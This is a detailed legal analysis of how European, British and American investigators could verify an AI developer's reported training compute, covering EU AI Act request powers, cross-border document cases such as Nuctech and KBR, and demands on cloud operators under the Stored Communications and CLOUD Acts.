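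An operator could hand over its bill voluntarily, but under the rules on Commission proceedings, anyone who volunteers documents accepts that the developer's side may get access to them. Normally only named outside lawyers and experts see the full versions, but an operator that earns most of its revenue from that developer might still hesitate.

Before a developer outside the EU places a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the EU (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The AI Office can address the representative instead of the developer, so the Commission doesn't need to serve papers abroad for the deadline on a request to start running.

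The representative must check that the documentation exists and keep a copy available for ten years. It has no duty to hold the underlying logs, so it can prove what the developer reported but usually not whether the report was true. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office immediately. Such a resignation would be a good reason to open a compute inquiry. Open-source models are also exempt from the representative requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

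The Commission may still have time to impose a fine when a foreign case moves slowly. It has five years to do so, and if the conduct is ongoing, that period starts only when the conduct ends. Each information request restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years, which is paused during court proceedings.

### Whether "hosting" includes the training cluster

If the answers to an Article 91 request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Its access can be through APIs (interfaces that let one program use another) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing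 Act*.

Under Article 2(2) of that regulation, the Commission may request access to, among other things, the source code, the weights (the model's parameter values) and "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". In ordinary technical use, a host is a machine that stores or runs the finished model. The Commission could therefore request access to the Malaysian chips that trained a ByteDance model if ByteDance also used them to answer European users' questions, but if it served the model from Ireland, the Irish machines would be the host.

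An investigator could argue that a cluster also hosts a model while training it, since the weights are in the chips' memory and the checkpoints are on the disks. That argument might work during a run, but it is weak once the developer has left and the operator has wiped the machines. It also has to fit the parent law, because an implementing regulation can't enlarge the power it implements. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a data center that once held the model is hard to describe as part of it.

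The list of access in the same paragraph is open-ended, and it includes "internal access" and every level of access that the developer gives its employees. Engineers who work on a model can usually open its training logs from their desks, wherever the cluster was. If the Commission got the same accounts, it could read the speed in tokens per second and the number of chips directly. The developer could object that a log is a record about the model, not part of it. The Commission would reply that one purpose of an evaluation is to assess compliance, including whether the documentation is correct. No court has settled the point, so a careful investigator would also request the logs under Article 91.

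Access to the weights helps even if every log is gone. Evaluators can count the parameters and enter the count in the six-operations formula. The main unknown is then the number of training tokens, which they cannot reliably recover from the weights. For a model of 200 billion parameters, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 8.3 trillion tokens, so the case would depend on whether the developer trained on more than that.

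The developer provides all of this access. On a rented cluster, it can share its own login with officials but cannot give them access to the operator's billing system or building.

### Whether the Commission may inspect a site

The AI Act gives the Commission no power to enter premises, inside or outside the EU, to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 let it request information and technical access, and the implementing regulation does not add a power to visit sites.

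The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, strengthens this conclusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) created Article 75a, under which AI Office staff can enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. But they can use these powers only to supervise certain AI *systems*, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Training compute falls under the Act's separate rules on *models*, and the amendment left the investigative powers in those rules unchanged. Because the legislators wrote an inspection power and did not give it to model investigators, it would be difficult to argue that those investigators have one by implication.

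Article 75a still matters to a compute case in one situation, when an inspection about something else turns up training records. For example, the AI Office might properly inspect a developer's Dublin office over its chatbot and find the training logs of the underlying model. The Office may use information from the inspection only for the purposes of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so it has an argument for using the logs in a case about the model. Planning the inspection to find the logs would be much riskier. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections because the Commission had briefed its officials beforehand on a suspicion outside the scope of the first inspection. That ruling concerned competition law, but it rested on rights of defence that AI companies also have.

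Even within the EU, the new power may not cover the data center. It applies to premises "of the operator concerned", and in the AI Act "operator" means a company with a role in supplying or using the AI system, such as its provider or deployer. A cloud company that only rents out chips is not an operator. The premises must also be "located in the Union", which excludes data centers in Johor.

### The first requests, August 2026

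The Commission first used its power to request information on August 24, 2026. More than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the companies that received the safety questions. She said they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

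Euractiv reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The safety questions covered cybersecurity, the physical protection of infrastructure, measures against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their special duties. Mätzler founded Prighter, which acts as a representative for AI developers, and so writes as someone who handles the requests on the companies' behalf.

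The subjects Virkkunen described do not include training compute or training location, but Virkkunen was summarizing, so the requests could still include a question about either. The closest subject is physical protection, since a full answer might name the data centers where a developer keeps its weights, though the developer may have trained the model elsewhere.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in EU law, and in the new Article 75a, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not answer it falsely. Article 91, however, has only one kind of request. Euractiv reported that companies are legally obliged to reply, but that a fine for not replying would come only after the Commission had sent a second request.

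The AI Office usually relies on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers rather than formal requests. The European Commission calls these dialogues a first tool of choice and has held them since 2025. They may well cover compute, but outsiders would not know. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

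In an open letter to EU leaders, described in the same newsletter, three AI policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims, "such as on compute use". The groups were campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their complaint is consistent with what is publicly known about the August requests. A shortage of staff may be part of the explanation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small and cites a recommendation, also from Pour Demain, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

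### Models that are not on the EU market

These powers apply only if the Act covers the developer. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, but excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Another clause extends the Act to foreign companies when people use an AI system's output in the EU, but it does not mention models. On a narrow reading, a developer that trains a model in Malaysia using 10^26 FLOP and offers it only in Asia has no obligations to the Commission.

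The case for a wider reading starts from recital 97, under which a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own product and supplies that product. The recital makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should *always* be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that a developer cannot use the exception for a model with systemic risk.

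How much that adds depends on where the internal use happens. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user, or uses it itself, *in the Union*. If a company lets engineers in Paris write code with its strongest, unreleased model, then on the Commission's reading the AI Office would have a fair claim to the model's compute figure. If only engineers in Hangzhou use it, the claim is much weaker. Someone could still rely on the word "always" in the recital, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital has no binding force of its own and cannot override a law's articles.

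The better argument for reaching a model early comes from Article 52. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. That can happen during training, months before a release, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading that every duty begins with the first sale. Defenders of that reading can answer that the article applies only to models intended for the EU market. Both sides could then agree that the duty covers a model with a planned European launch, but they would still disagree about a model whose developer has not decided whether to launch there, or says it has not.

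A developer can also clearly rule out distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for sale there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. A start-up in Berlin could therefore owe the Commission a compute figure for a training run in Johor. It would have no logs, lease or invoices from the run, and its only source for the figure might be what the developer had published.

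## Demanding records from the developer and its affiliates

Unlike the start-up in Berlin, which has no logs to hand over, a large developer has them somewhere in its group of companies. An investigator has to decide which company to name in the demand.

Suppose a parent company in Beijing developed a model, trained it on rented chips in Johor, and sells access to it in Europe through a subsidiary in Dublin. An affiliate in Singapore signed the lease for the chips and keeps the training and scheduler logs on its own servers. An outside firm in Rotterdam acts as the authorised representative that the AI Act requires.

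| Addressee | Records it can normally produce | Pressure available to a European investigator | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent in Beijing | Its own files and those of companies it controls, including the logs | Fines it can collect from the group's European business | Europe has no power over a Chinese company's files |
| Affiliate in Singapore | Lease, invoices, logs | Very little if it does no business in Europe | It is not the developer |
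| Subsidiary in Dublin | Sales contracts, staff email, any system its employees can open | Court orders and fines, and a search where the law provides for one | The logs belong to another company |
| Representative in Rotterdam | Technical documentation, correspondence with the AI Office | Little beyond its own duties | It never had the logs |

The parent company can supply the most records but is the hardest to compel, so investigators often address one demand to several companies. According to the Court of Appeal's *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024), Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, addressed a single notice in April 2022 to BMW's British subsidiary, its German parent and every other company in the same "undertaking". In competition law, an undertaking is all the companies that act together as one business.

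A notice like that would not work under the AI Act, because the Act obliges only the provider to answer. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If the Singapore affiliate's name is on the customer contracts, the group could argue that the affiliate is the provider and that the Beijing company does not have to answer. Investigators can use their first letter to ask each company which of them accepts that role.

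Some countries also object to foreign officials serving binding orders on their territory. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) avoided this problem in 2017 by handing its notice to an executive of an American company at a meeting in London, though the notice later failed for another reason.

The investigator may be able to put real pressure only on the local subsidiary. European, British and American courts use different tests to decide whether the subsidiary must obtain the logs from Singapore.

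### Europe and the Nuctech mailboxes

In April 2024 European Commission officials inspected the offices of the Polish and Dutch subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. They acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission act against foreign state funding that distorts competition in the EU. The EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) describes what happened. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees. The subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens and that their email was on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told the subsidiaries to place a legal hold on the mailboxes, which bars anyone from deleting their contents, and to make the data available by May 27. On May 29 the subsidiaries asked the court to annul the inspection decision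 and the requests that followed it, and to suspend them in the meantime.

The court's president refused the suspension on August 12, 2024, in case T-284/24 R. He began with the effects ground. EU law can apply to conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, so he concluded that the Commission must also be able to request information from companies abroad to find out whether they broke EU law.

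He then noted that the inspection power covers information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and that the subsidiaries had not explained why the mailboxes fell outside that description. They did not claim that their staff could not reach the data from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They argued that the parent company should answer, because the data was in China. They also invoked Chinese law, without showing that it covered these mailboxes or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission.

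The first step moves quickly from a power to make rules to a power to collect evidence, which international law restricts more tightly. A demand backed by a fine falls between the two, since no official crosses the border but somebody in China has to act on a European order. In *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, Batchelor, Junck and colleagues think the order may be open to challenge on this point. They also think the court did not strictly need this reasoning, because the application failed on other grounds as well.

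The order decided only whether to suspend the Commission's demands while the main case continued, and the president wrote that he was not prejudging that case. On March 21, 2025, in case C-720/24 P(R), the vice-president of the Court of Justice dismissed Nuctech's appeal because the company had not shown that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before a final judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies* explains that this made it unnecessary to examine the other grounds. Both orders concern interim relief, so neither settles whether the Commission may demand data from a server in China.

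On April 14, 2026, an enlarged panel of the General Court heard the main Nuctech case, Europe's leading case on the subject. The dispute concerns 21 mailboxes that Nuctech had archived in China before there was any suspicion against it, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, Nuctech's law firm. Nuctech also told the judges that officials had made it hand over digital information "under duress", according to MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*. In mid-June, more than two years after the inspection, the court had still not ruled, Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reported, and by then China had forbidden anyone to help carry out the Commission's demands.

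The president's reasoning makes it difficult to refuse to produce the logs in Singapore if an engineer in Dublin can open them from a work laptop. The investigator should still expect an argument that training logs are a different kind of record. The president stressed that Nuctech's employees used the mailboxes every day for their work in the EU. A training log from Johor records work in Malaysia, and an engineer in Dublin may have had permission to open it without ever doing so. The link to Europe would be stronger if the Dublin team had helped run the training or used the log to fix a fault in the model it sells.

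The order helps much less if nobody in Dublin can open the logs. Batchelor and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a subsidiary must then obtain data from its parent. They say that in competition inspections the Commission limits itself to data that the local company can reach in the ordinary course of business. Freshfields' *Strategic risk spotlight on EU-China investigations* (2024) points out that the president also did not consider who owned or controlled the files. A company might therefore still argue that access alone is not enough.

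Archived logs are a harder case because a developer often moves its logs to cheaper storage once a run is over, and the engineers' ordinary accounts may no longer open them. If the General Court finds that Nuctech's archived mailboxes were accessible, an investigator could argue the same about a log that staff at the Dublin subsidiary could open last year and can recover by filing a ticket with IT. If the court finds that they weren't, investigators would be unable to get many logs of finished runs through a subsidiary.

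Nuctech also differs from an AI compute case because it concerned an inspection. In a compute case, the Commission would use its power to request information, which does not require the information to be accessible from Europe. A provider in Beijing would have to answer from its own files wherever it keeps them, and the president's view that the Commission may question companies abroad supports this. The remaining dispute would be about the Singapore affiliate's files, and a parent that owns the affiliate outright will struggle to explain why it cannot ask for them.

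### Britain: KBR, BMW and Volkswagen

British courts presume that Parliament did not intend a statutory power to apply abroad, and then look for signs that it did.

The SFO eventually lost because of that presumption. It was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company, and sent the subsidiary a notice for documents in April 2017. The subsidiary produced some and said that other material, if it existed, was with its parent in the United States. So the SFO delivered a second notice, addressed to the parent, KBR, Inc., at the London meeting. KBR, Inc. had never carried on business in Britain, but a lower court upheld the notice because it found a "sufficient connection" between the parent and Britain.

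In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), all five UK Supreme Court judges rejected the sufficient-connection test as a rewriting of the statute. The 1987 act that created the SFO's power did not mention foreign companies' documents abroad. Its history suggested that Parliament expected the SFO to get foreign evidence through cooperation with other governments, and later acts had expanded that system and added safeguards on how investigators use the documents. The judges thought it unlikely that Parliament also wanted the SFO to bypass that system by threatening foreign companies with prosecution. But they accepted that the SFO could make a British company produce documents it holds overseas.

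The CMA had more success. It suspected car makers of a cartel over the recycling of old vehicles, and believed they had agreed parts of it abroad. BMW's British subsidiary replied to the 2022 notice that it could not "access or call for" the German parent's documents. The parent then declined to answer further, saying the CMA had no power over it. The CMA fined the parent £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day of delay (about £5.5 million a year). Volkswagen's parent company challenged a similar notice.

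The car makers won the first ruling in 2023. The judges limited the words "any person" in the Competition Act to those with a connection to Britain, and held that the British subsidiaries had to produce only what they possessed or legally controlled. One of the court's worries, quoted by Ashurst, was that the CMA's reading would make a single notice bind every company in a group. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2024. The act exists to stop cartels that harm the British market, including ones formed elsewhere, and the appeal judges thought that if the CMA's power stopped at the border, conspirators would have "a perverse incentive" to organize abroad.

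In *A win for the CMA*, Macfarlanes expected the judgment to have limited importance because a bill then before Parliament would close the gap anyway. Parliament passed the bill as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which gives the CMA's power express effect abroad and ties the maximum penalties for ignoring a notice to worldwide turnover.

None of the four compute laws is British, so these cases mainly show how a British court might read a future one. Suppose the developer has a London subsidiary instead of one in Dublin. If the subsidiary has its own copy of the logs on a Singapore server, even a power like the SFO's would cover them. If it can only view the affiliate's copy, the argument is weaker, because being able to read a file is not the same as holding it. According to Travers Smith, nobody in the BMW and Volkswagen litigation disputed that the British subsidiaries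 had to produce overseas documents under their control.

If the London office cannot open the logs, an investigator with the SFO's power would have to ask Singapore's government for help, while one with the CMA's power could demand them from the parent in Beijing and fine it for not answering. A court would probably treat a compute law more like the Competition Act, since both regulate companies abroad because of harm at home. A legislature that wants the broader power can avoid a dispute over its reach by stating in the law that it covers foreign companies and records held abroad.

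### The American control test

In the United States, a company that receives a valid subpoena must produce the documents in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are located. The federal appeals court in New York stated this rule in 1983, when it upheld a subpoena to Marc Rich, a Swiss commodity trader. An investigator has to establish first that the court has jurisdiction over the company, and then that the company controls the records.

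The best-known examples are two cases from the early 1980s involving the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. Federal prosecutors in Florida sought customer records from its Caribbean branches by serving grand jury subpoenas on its Miami office. The bank objected that Bahamian secrecy law forbade disclosure. In 1982 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, upheld a finding of contempt. In a second case two years later, it upheld fines of $25,000 a day that had reached $1.825 million.

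Control was easy to establish in those cases because the Miami office and the Caribbean branches belonged to a single corporation. The cases are strong precedent against a developer that operates in San Francisco through a branch and keeps its own logs in Singapore. Most foreign developers would instead have a separate American subsidiary, and then it matters whether the company that receives the demand owns the company that holds the records or is owned by it.

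An American parent normally controls the documents of a foreign subsidiary it owns outright, because it can order the subsidiary to send them. If an American developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi through such a subsidiary, a subpoena to its California headquarters should cover the training logs. The outcome is less certain for a joint venture with an Emirati partner, and may depend on which records the venture agreement lets each partner inspect.

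A subsidiary can rarely give orders to its parent. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to enforce a US trade agency's subpoena against ASAT, Inc., the American arm of a Hong Kong chip-packaging group. The agency had not shown that ASAT, Inc. controlled the documents it wanted, which other companies in the group held abroad. Shared branding and common ownership do not normally prove that a subsidiary controls its parent's files.

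Courts also disagree about what control means. Some require a legal right to obtain the documents on demand. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took that view in a 1999 case about citric acid price-fixing, and found that the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand did not control the files of its Swiss counterpart. Federal courts in New York have also accepted a practical ability to obtain the documents. To judge practical ability, courts look at whether the companies share managers, whether they routinely exchange documents, and whether both took part in the events under investigation.

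If an engineer at the developer's San Francisco subsidiary opens the Singapore logs every week, the investigator would have a good argument in New York that the subsidiary controls them. In California, the company could respond that the subsidiary has no right to demand the logs, because the parent merely allows the engineer to see them and could withdraw that permission at any time. A services agreement that entitles the subsidiary to the training records it needs would defeat that argument, so the investigator should request the agreements between group companies in the first demand. If the engineer has no access to the logs, the investigator has to subpoena the parent.

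A 2019 D.C. Circuit ruling shows what that takes. Prosecutors were investigating a Hong Kong company that they suspected of moving over $100 million for a North Korean state entity, and they wanted records from three Chinese banks. Two had American branches and had accepted American jurisdiction in agreements with the Federal Reserve when they opened those branches. The third had no American branch, only correspondent accounts, which are accounts at American banks that it used to handle dollar payments. A statute allows the government to subpoena any foreign bank with such an account for records related to the account, including records kept abroad.

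The court upheld contempt findings against all three, with fines of $50,000 a day. It also weighed China's interests, an exercise known as comity, but they did not change the result. It found jurisdiction over the third bank because the records concerned payments that had passed through the bank's American accounts.

Much of that reasoning depends on banking law. Foreign developers sign no agreement with the Federal Reserve, and no American statute makes the sale of an AI model a ground for demanding its training logs from abroad. An investigator would have to argue that the developer's American sales are closely enough connected to the records demanded. That argument is plausible for records about the model on sale, but difficult for records about a model the developer never offered to Americans. The bank rulings also came from federal criminal investigations, whereas California's Attorney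 General would be relying on state subpoena powers in a civil matter. A state court would have to find that it has jurisdiction over the parent in Beijing.

### The freedom to organize computer systems

*Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that, at the April 2026 hearing, Nuctech warned the judges against interfering with a company's freedom to structure its IT. Developers will make the same argument, and theirs is stronger, because competitors could learn from training logs how a company builds its models. A careful developer gives access only to people who need the logs, which would exclude a sales office in Dublin. The AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to have adequate cybersecurity. It would be odd if the Commission could treat such a restriction as obstruction, or make a small office answer for files that its group has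 good reason to keep from it.

The General Court's president accepted that companies may store their data where they like, but said they cannot use that freedom to refuse the Commission access to information that their European staff use. Otherwise, the reach of an investigation would depend on where a company's servers are, companies could escape by moving their data, and groups run from abroad would have an advantage over European ones.

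This reply is convincing about the location of a server. It works less well against a restriction on access, because a test based on what the Dublin office can open makes legal reach depend on an account permission instead of a server's location, and an administrator can change that permission in a minute. Batchelor and colleagues already advise companies to consider whether they can separate their systems, so that they can show that European staff cannot get in without help from abroad. If developers take that advice, investigators will find fewer local offices that can open the logs.

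The investigator can deal with this in two ways. The first is to address the parent directly, which makes both the server and the permissions irrelevant but leaves the investigator dependent on fines. The second is to look at when and why the restriction began. Security is a believable reason if the developer closed the logs to Dublin two years before anyone asked about the model. If it closed them the week after the first letter, the investigator has a record that Dublin had access and good reason to ask why it ended.

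### Drafting the demand

A preservation letter should go out before the lawyers start arguing about jurisdiction. A company can accept it more easily than a demand for the records, because nothing has to leave the country where the logs are. BMW's British and German companies both promised to keep relevant documents, even though the German parent refused to produce them. Nuctech, however, challenged the legal hold along with everything else. The letter should name training and scheduler logs, checkpoints, invoices, and the records of who could open each system. It should also ask the company to switch off automatic deletion and to copy any logs still on rented machines before the lease ends.

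The demand itself has to explain what the investigator suspects and why the records would help. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. The company could not tell whether the information was necessary, and neither could the judges. "All documents relating to training" invites the same fate. A better demand gives the model's name, the compute figure the developer reported, the reason for doubting it and the rule for counting compute, and then asks for:

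1. The scheduler's entry for every job that contributed to the model, in the scheduler's own export format, with the machines used and the start and end times.
2. The training log for each job, with one row per training step showing the time, the step number, the tokens processed and the number of chips.
3. A list of every system that holds or has held these records, the company that runs each one, and the local employees who could open it on a date before the preservation letter.
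4. For any record the company does not produce, where it is, who can open it, and what the company did to get it.

The fourth item is based on the British Competition Act, which lets the CMA require a person who does not produce a document to state where it is. It requires an office like BMW's British subsidiary to say who can call for the files. The third item provides the evidence about access that a court would want under the European test, and helps show control under the American one.

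If the investigator knows a system's name, the demand should use it. Job advertisements, technical papers and former employees often reveal which scheduler or experiment-tracking program a developer uses. A company can interpret "training records" narrowly, but a request for a named scheduler's job-accounting table for a named cluster is harder to misunderstand.

A demand for training logs is also small. For example, training a model of 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 16 million tokens per step, the run has 625,000 steps. With one 100-byte row per step, the whole log is about 63 megabytes. It need not contain model weights, training text or personal data, so the developer has less room to object on grounds of burden, secrecy or privacy. Asking for mailboxes as well would give up that advantage, so an investigator should leave them for a second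 demand if the logs raise questions about what somebody knew.

### Recognizing an incomplete answer

A claim of "no access" without an explanation is the easiest sign to spot. The General Court's president noted that Nuctech's subsidiaries had not explained why they could not reach the data, how Chinese law applied to companies established in Europe, whether they had sought permission, or whether they could supply the information another way. An investigator can ask the developer each of these questions. A developer with a real obstacle can usually produce a written refusal from its parent, a screenshot of a denied login or an application to a ministry.

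Definitions in a reply can also hide gaps. A reply that covers records held by "the Company" may be true of the Dublin subsidiary but leave out Singapore, and one about "the training run" may cover the main run but omit the fine-tuning that followed. Comparing the reply's definitions with those in the demand before reading the figures can reveal these gaps.

Some developers will send a spreadsheet that calculates the total instead of the underlying log. Even an honest spreadsheet can be useless as a check, because it repeats the reported figure in more detail. The investigator can pick three dates and ask for the scheduler's raw entries for those days. Real logs include failed jobs, restarts and machines that drop out, so a six-week run on thousands of chips with no interruptions would be surprising.

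The investigator can also look for missing records by comparing the chip-hours leased with the chip-hours logged. If the affiliate leased 2,304 B200 chips for 180 days, it paid for about 10 million chip-hours. Suppose the scheduler entries account for 6 million. Some of the remaining 4 million may have been idle time, and some may have gone to inference or another model. But at 35% utilization, 4 million chip-hours are enough for more than 10^25 FLOP, so they could include an entire training run above the European threshold. The developer should be able to account for those hours from the same scheduler. If it cannot, the investigator needs the operator's records.

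## Getting records from cloud and data-center operators

An operator may be able to explain the missing 4 million chip-hours because it keeps its own records of how its machines ran, for billing and repairs, regardless of what the developer tells a regulator. For example, it can use power readings to tell busy chips from idle ones without opening any of the customer's files. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt when it works hard and, as a rough assumption, 0.15 kilowatts when idle. Over 4 million chip-hours, idle chips would use about 600 megawatt-hours and busy ones up to 4,000.

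### What an operator can know without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of how governments could use operators as a check on AI developers. They worried that compute rules relied on developers' own reports and included no practical way to spot-check them. They judged that the billing and technical data operators already hold should be enough to recognize a large training run and to estimate its total operations by more than one method. To confirm what data went into a model, the operator would have to look at the customer's code or data.

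They also described a procedure that would suit a compute case. The developer tells the operator what it used the chips for, such as several small models instead of one large one. The operator compares that account with its own records and reports any mismatch to the regulator. A developer with 4 million unexplained chip-hours might well say it used them for small experiments. Small jobs normally run on separate groups of machines with little traffic between the groups, while one large run has all the machines exchanging data at regular intervals.

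Investigators need to know what an operator's "utilization" figure measures. The main utilization figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time a chip was running any program at all. It can be 98% during a training run that achieves only 35% of the chip's peak speed, so multiplying peak speed by that figure would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.8. Nvidia's chips also have counters that record how often the circuits for matrix arithmetic, which is most of the work in training, were active. Those readings are much better evidence, if the operator kept them.

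On a bare-metal lease, where the customer installs its own software, the operator often has no such counters, but it still has the contract, the bill and the power meters. Most servers also contain a small separate computer for remote maintenance, which can report power draw and temperature even when the operator has no login to the server. If the operator runs the switches that connect the servers, it can count the data passing through each port. These records could show that 2,304 chips worked together for nine weeks. They would only roughly indicate how much useful arithmetic the chips did, so in a close case the investigator would still depend on the developer's logs.

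Each operator also sees only its own share of the work. Suppose three operators each bill a developer for 1.5 million B200 hours. At 35% utilization, each share is about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which looks harmless, but the total is 1.3 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues wanted operators to report in a standard form so that regulators could add up such shares. They also wanted the same duties to apply when a company supplies chips to itself, since many leading developers are also large operators. When the developer is the operator, its records are still useful but don't provide an independent check.

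### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

American law has the most developed rules on compelling operators to hand over records, and they grew out of a dispute about email. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails from a server in Dublin. The government, relying on something close to the control test, argued that Microsoft's American staff could retrieve the emails without anyone entering Ireland.

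The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. It held that warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 had no effect abroad, and that the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where the emails were stored. The court left in place its earlier ruling on the commodity trader Marc Rich because that case concerned a company's own business records, whereas Microsoft was holding the emails for someone else. By that reasoning, US investigators could have obtained an operator's invoices for a cluster in Dublin even in 2016, but not the checkpoints on its disks.

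In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule in the Microsoft case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce the customer communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. The court dismissed the case as moot the following month. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) argues that the act is not the new surveillance power critics often describe, because it only made clear that the location of data is irrelevant and left the standard and procedure for demanding data unchanged.

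An American court must still have jurisdiction over the operator. This is easy to establish for Microsoft or Google, even when the cluster is in Johor. American companies ran about half of the foreign data-center capacity by investment value in the 2024 count. Aolani would have to produce records only if the court found enough connection between the company and the United States.

### Content, customer records and business records

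The 1986 act sorts what a provider holds into categories and sets a different requirement for each. Applied to a training lease, they look roughly like this:

| Kind of record | Examples | American instrument | Can a civil investigator compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Checkpoints, code, training logs on rented disks | Search warrant | No |
| Basic customer information | Name, address, length and type of service, session times, account that paid | Subpoena, including an agency's own | Yes |
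| Other customer records | Scheduler entries, traffic and power for the customer's machines | Court order or warrant in a criminal investigation | No |
| Operator's own business records | Chip purchases, building lease, electricity bills for the whole site | Ordinary subpoena | Yes |

To get a warrant, investigators must show probable cause that someone committed a crime. The court order requires specific facts suggesting that the records matter to "an ongoing criminal investigation". The act's text still lets investigators subpoena some stored content if the customer gets notice, but after a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, federal agencies and large operators came to treat a warrant as necessary.

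Judges developed these categories for email and telephone accounts, and they fit chip rental poorly. An investigator could argue that the hours on a chip-hour bill are "session times and durations" and that the chip model is the "type" of service. The operator could answer that Congress meant log-in times. The act also covers only companies that offer storage or processing to the public. A landlord that rents out only floor space and power offers neither, so an ordinary subpoena should cover whatever records it holds.

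Basic information can be enough to clear a developer. Suppose an operator confirms that a developer leased 2,304 B200s for 180 days. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform at most 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A Californian investigator would know that the run could not have passed the 10^26 threshold on that cluster unless the developer used a faster number format. A European investigator would learn much less from this, because the chips would pass the 10^25 threshold at any utilization above about 12%.

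The investigator should send the subpoena before suing anyone. In 2000, a federal court in California refused to let the Federal Trade Commission use a pretrial discovery subpoena to identify Netscape customers. The commission had already sued, and the Stored Communications Act mentions only administrative, grand jury and trial subpoenas.

The act forbids providers to volunteer customer records to a "governmental entity", but it defines that term as an American federal, state or local body, so the ban doesn't cover foreign governments. Under the act, an American operator could therefore send the EU's AI Office a customer's bill for chip-hours in response to an informal request, though not the contents of the customer's disks. It could not voluntarily send the same bill to California's Attorney General. The customer's contract is more likely to prevent the operator from helping the AI Office,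 because it normally allows disclosure of confidential information only when the law compels it.

### When no crime is involved

The penalties in the American and European compute laws are civil or administrative, so an investigator cannot use criminal powers just because a compute figure is wrong. Those powers may be available if the developer lied. Knowingly making a false statement to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and a false figure in a share prospectus could be securities fraud. Prosecutors could then seek a warrant for the training logs.

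A regulator cannot simply borrow those powers. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not automatically pass grand jury material to government lawyers who are preparing a civil suit. European law can be stricter. In a Lithuanian case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if telecom companies had kept phone data for fighting serious crime, authorities could not use it to discipline an official for misconduct. That ruling concerned a person's privacy in electronic communications, and an invoice between two companies is far less sensitive. Even so, a compute regulator that receives a prosecutor's file should find out how the prosecutor got each document before relying on it.

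### The agreements with Britain and Australia

The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements under which each country's authorities can send orders directly to providers in the other. Without such an agreement, American law stops American companies from giving customer content to foreign police. Only two agreements are in operation, one with Britain since October 2022 and one with Australia since January 2024. Daskal reported in March 2026 that talks with the EU and Canada had stalled.

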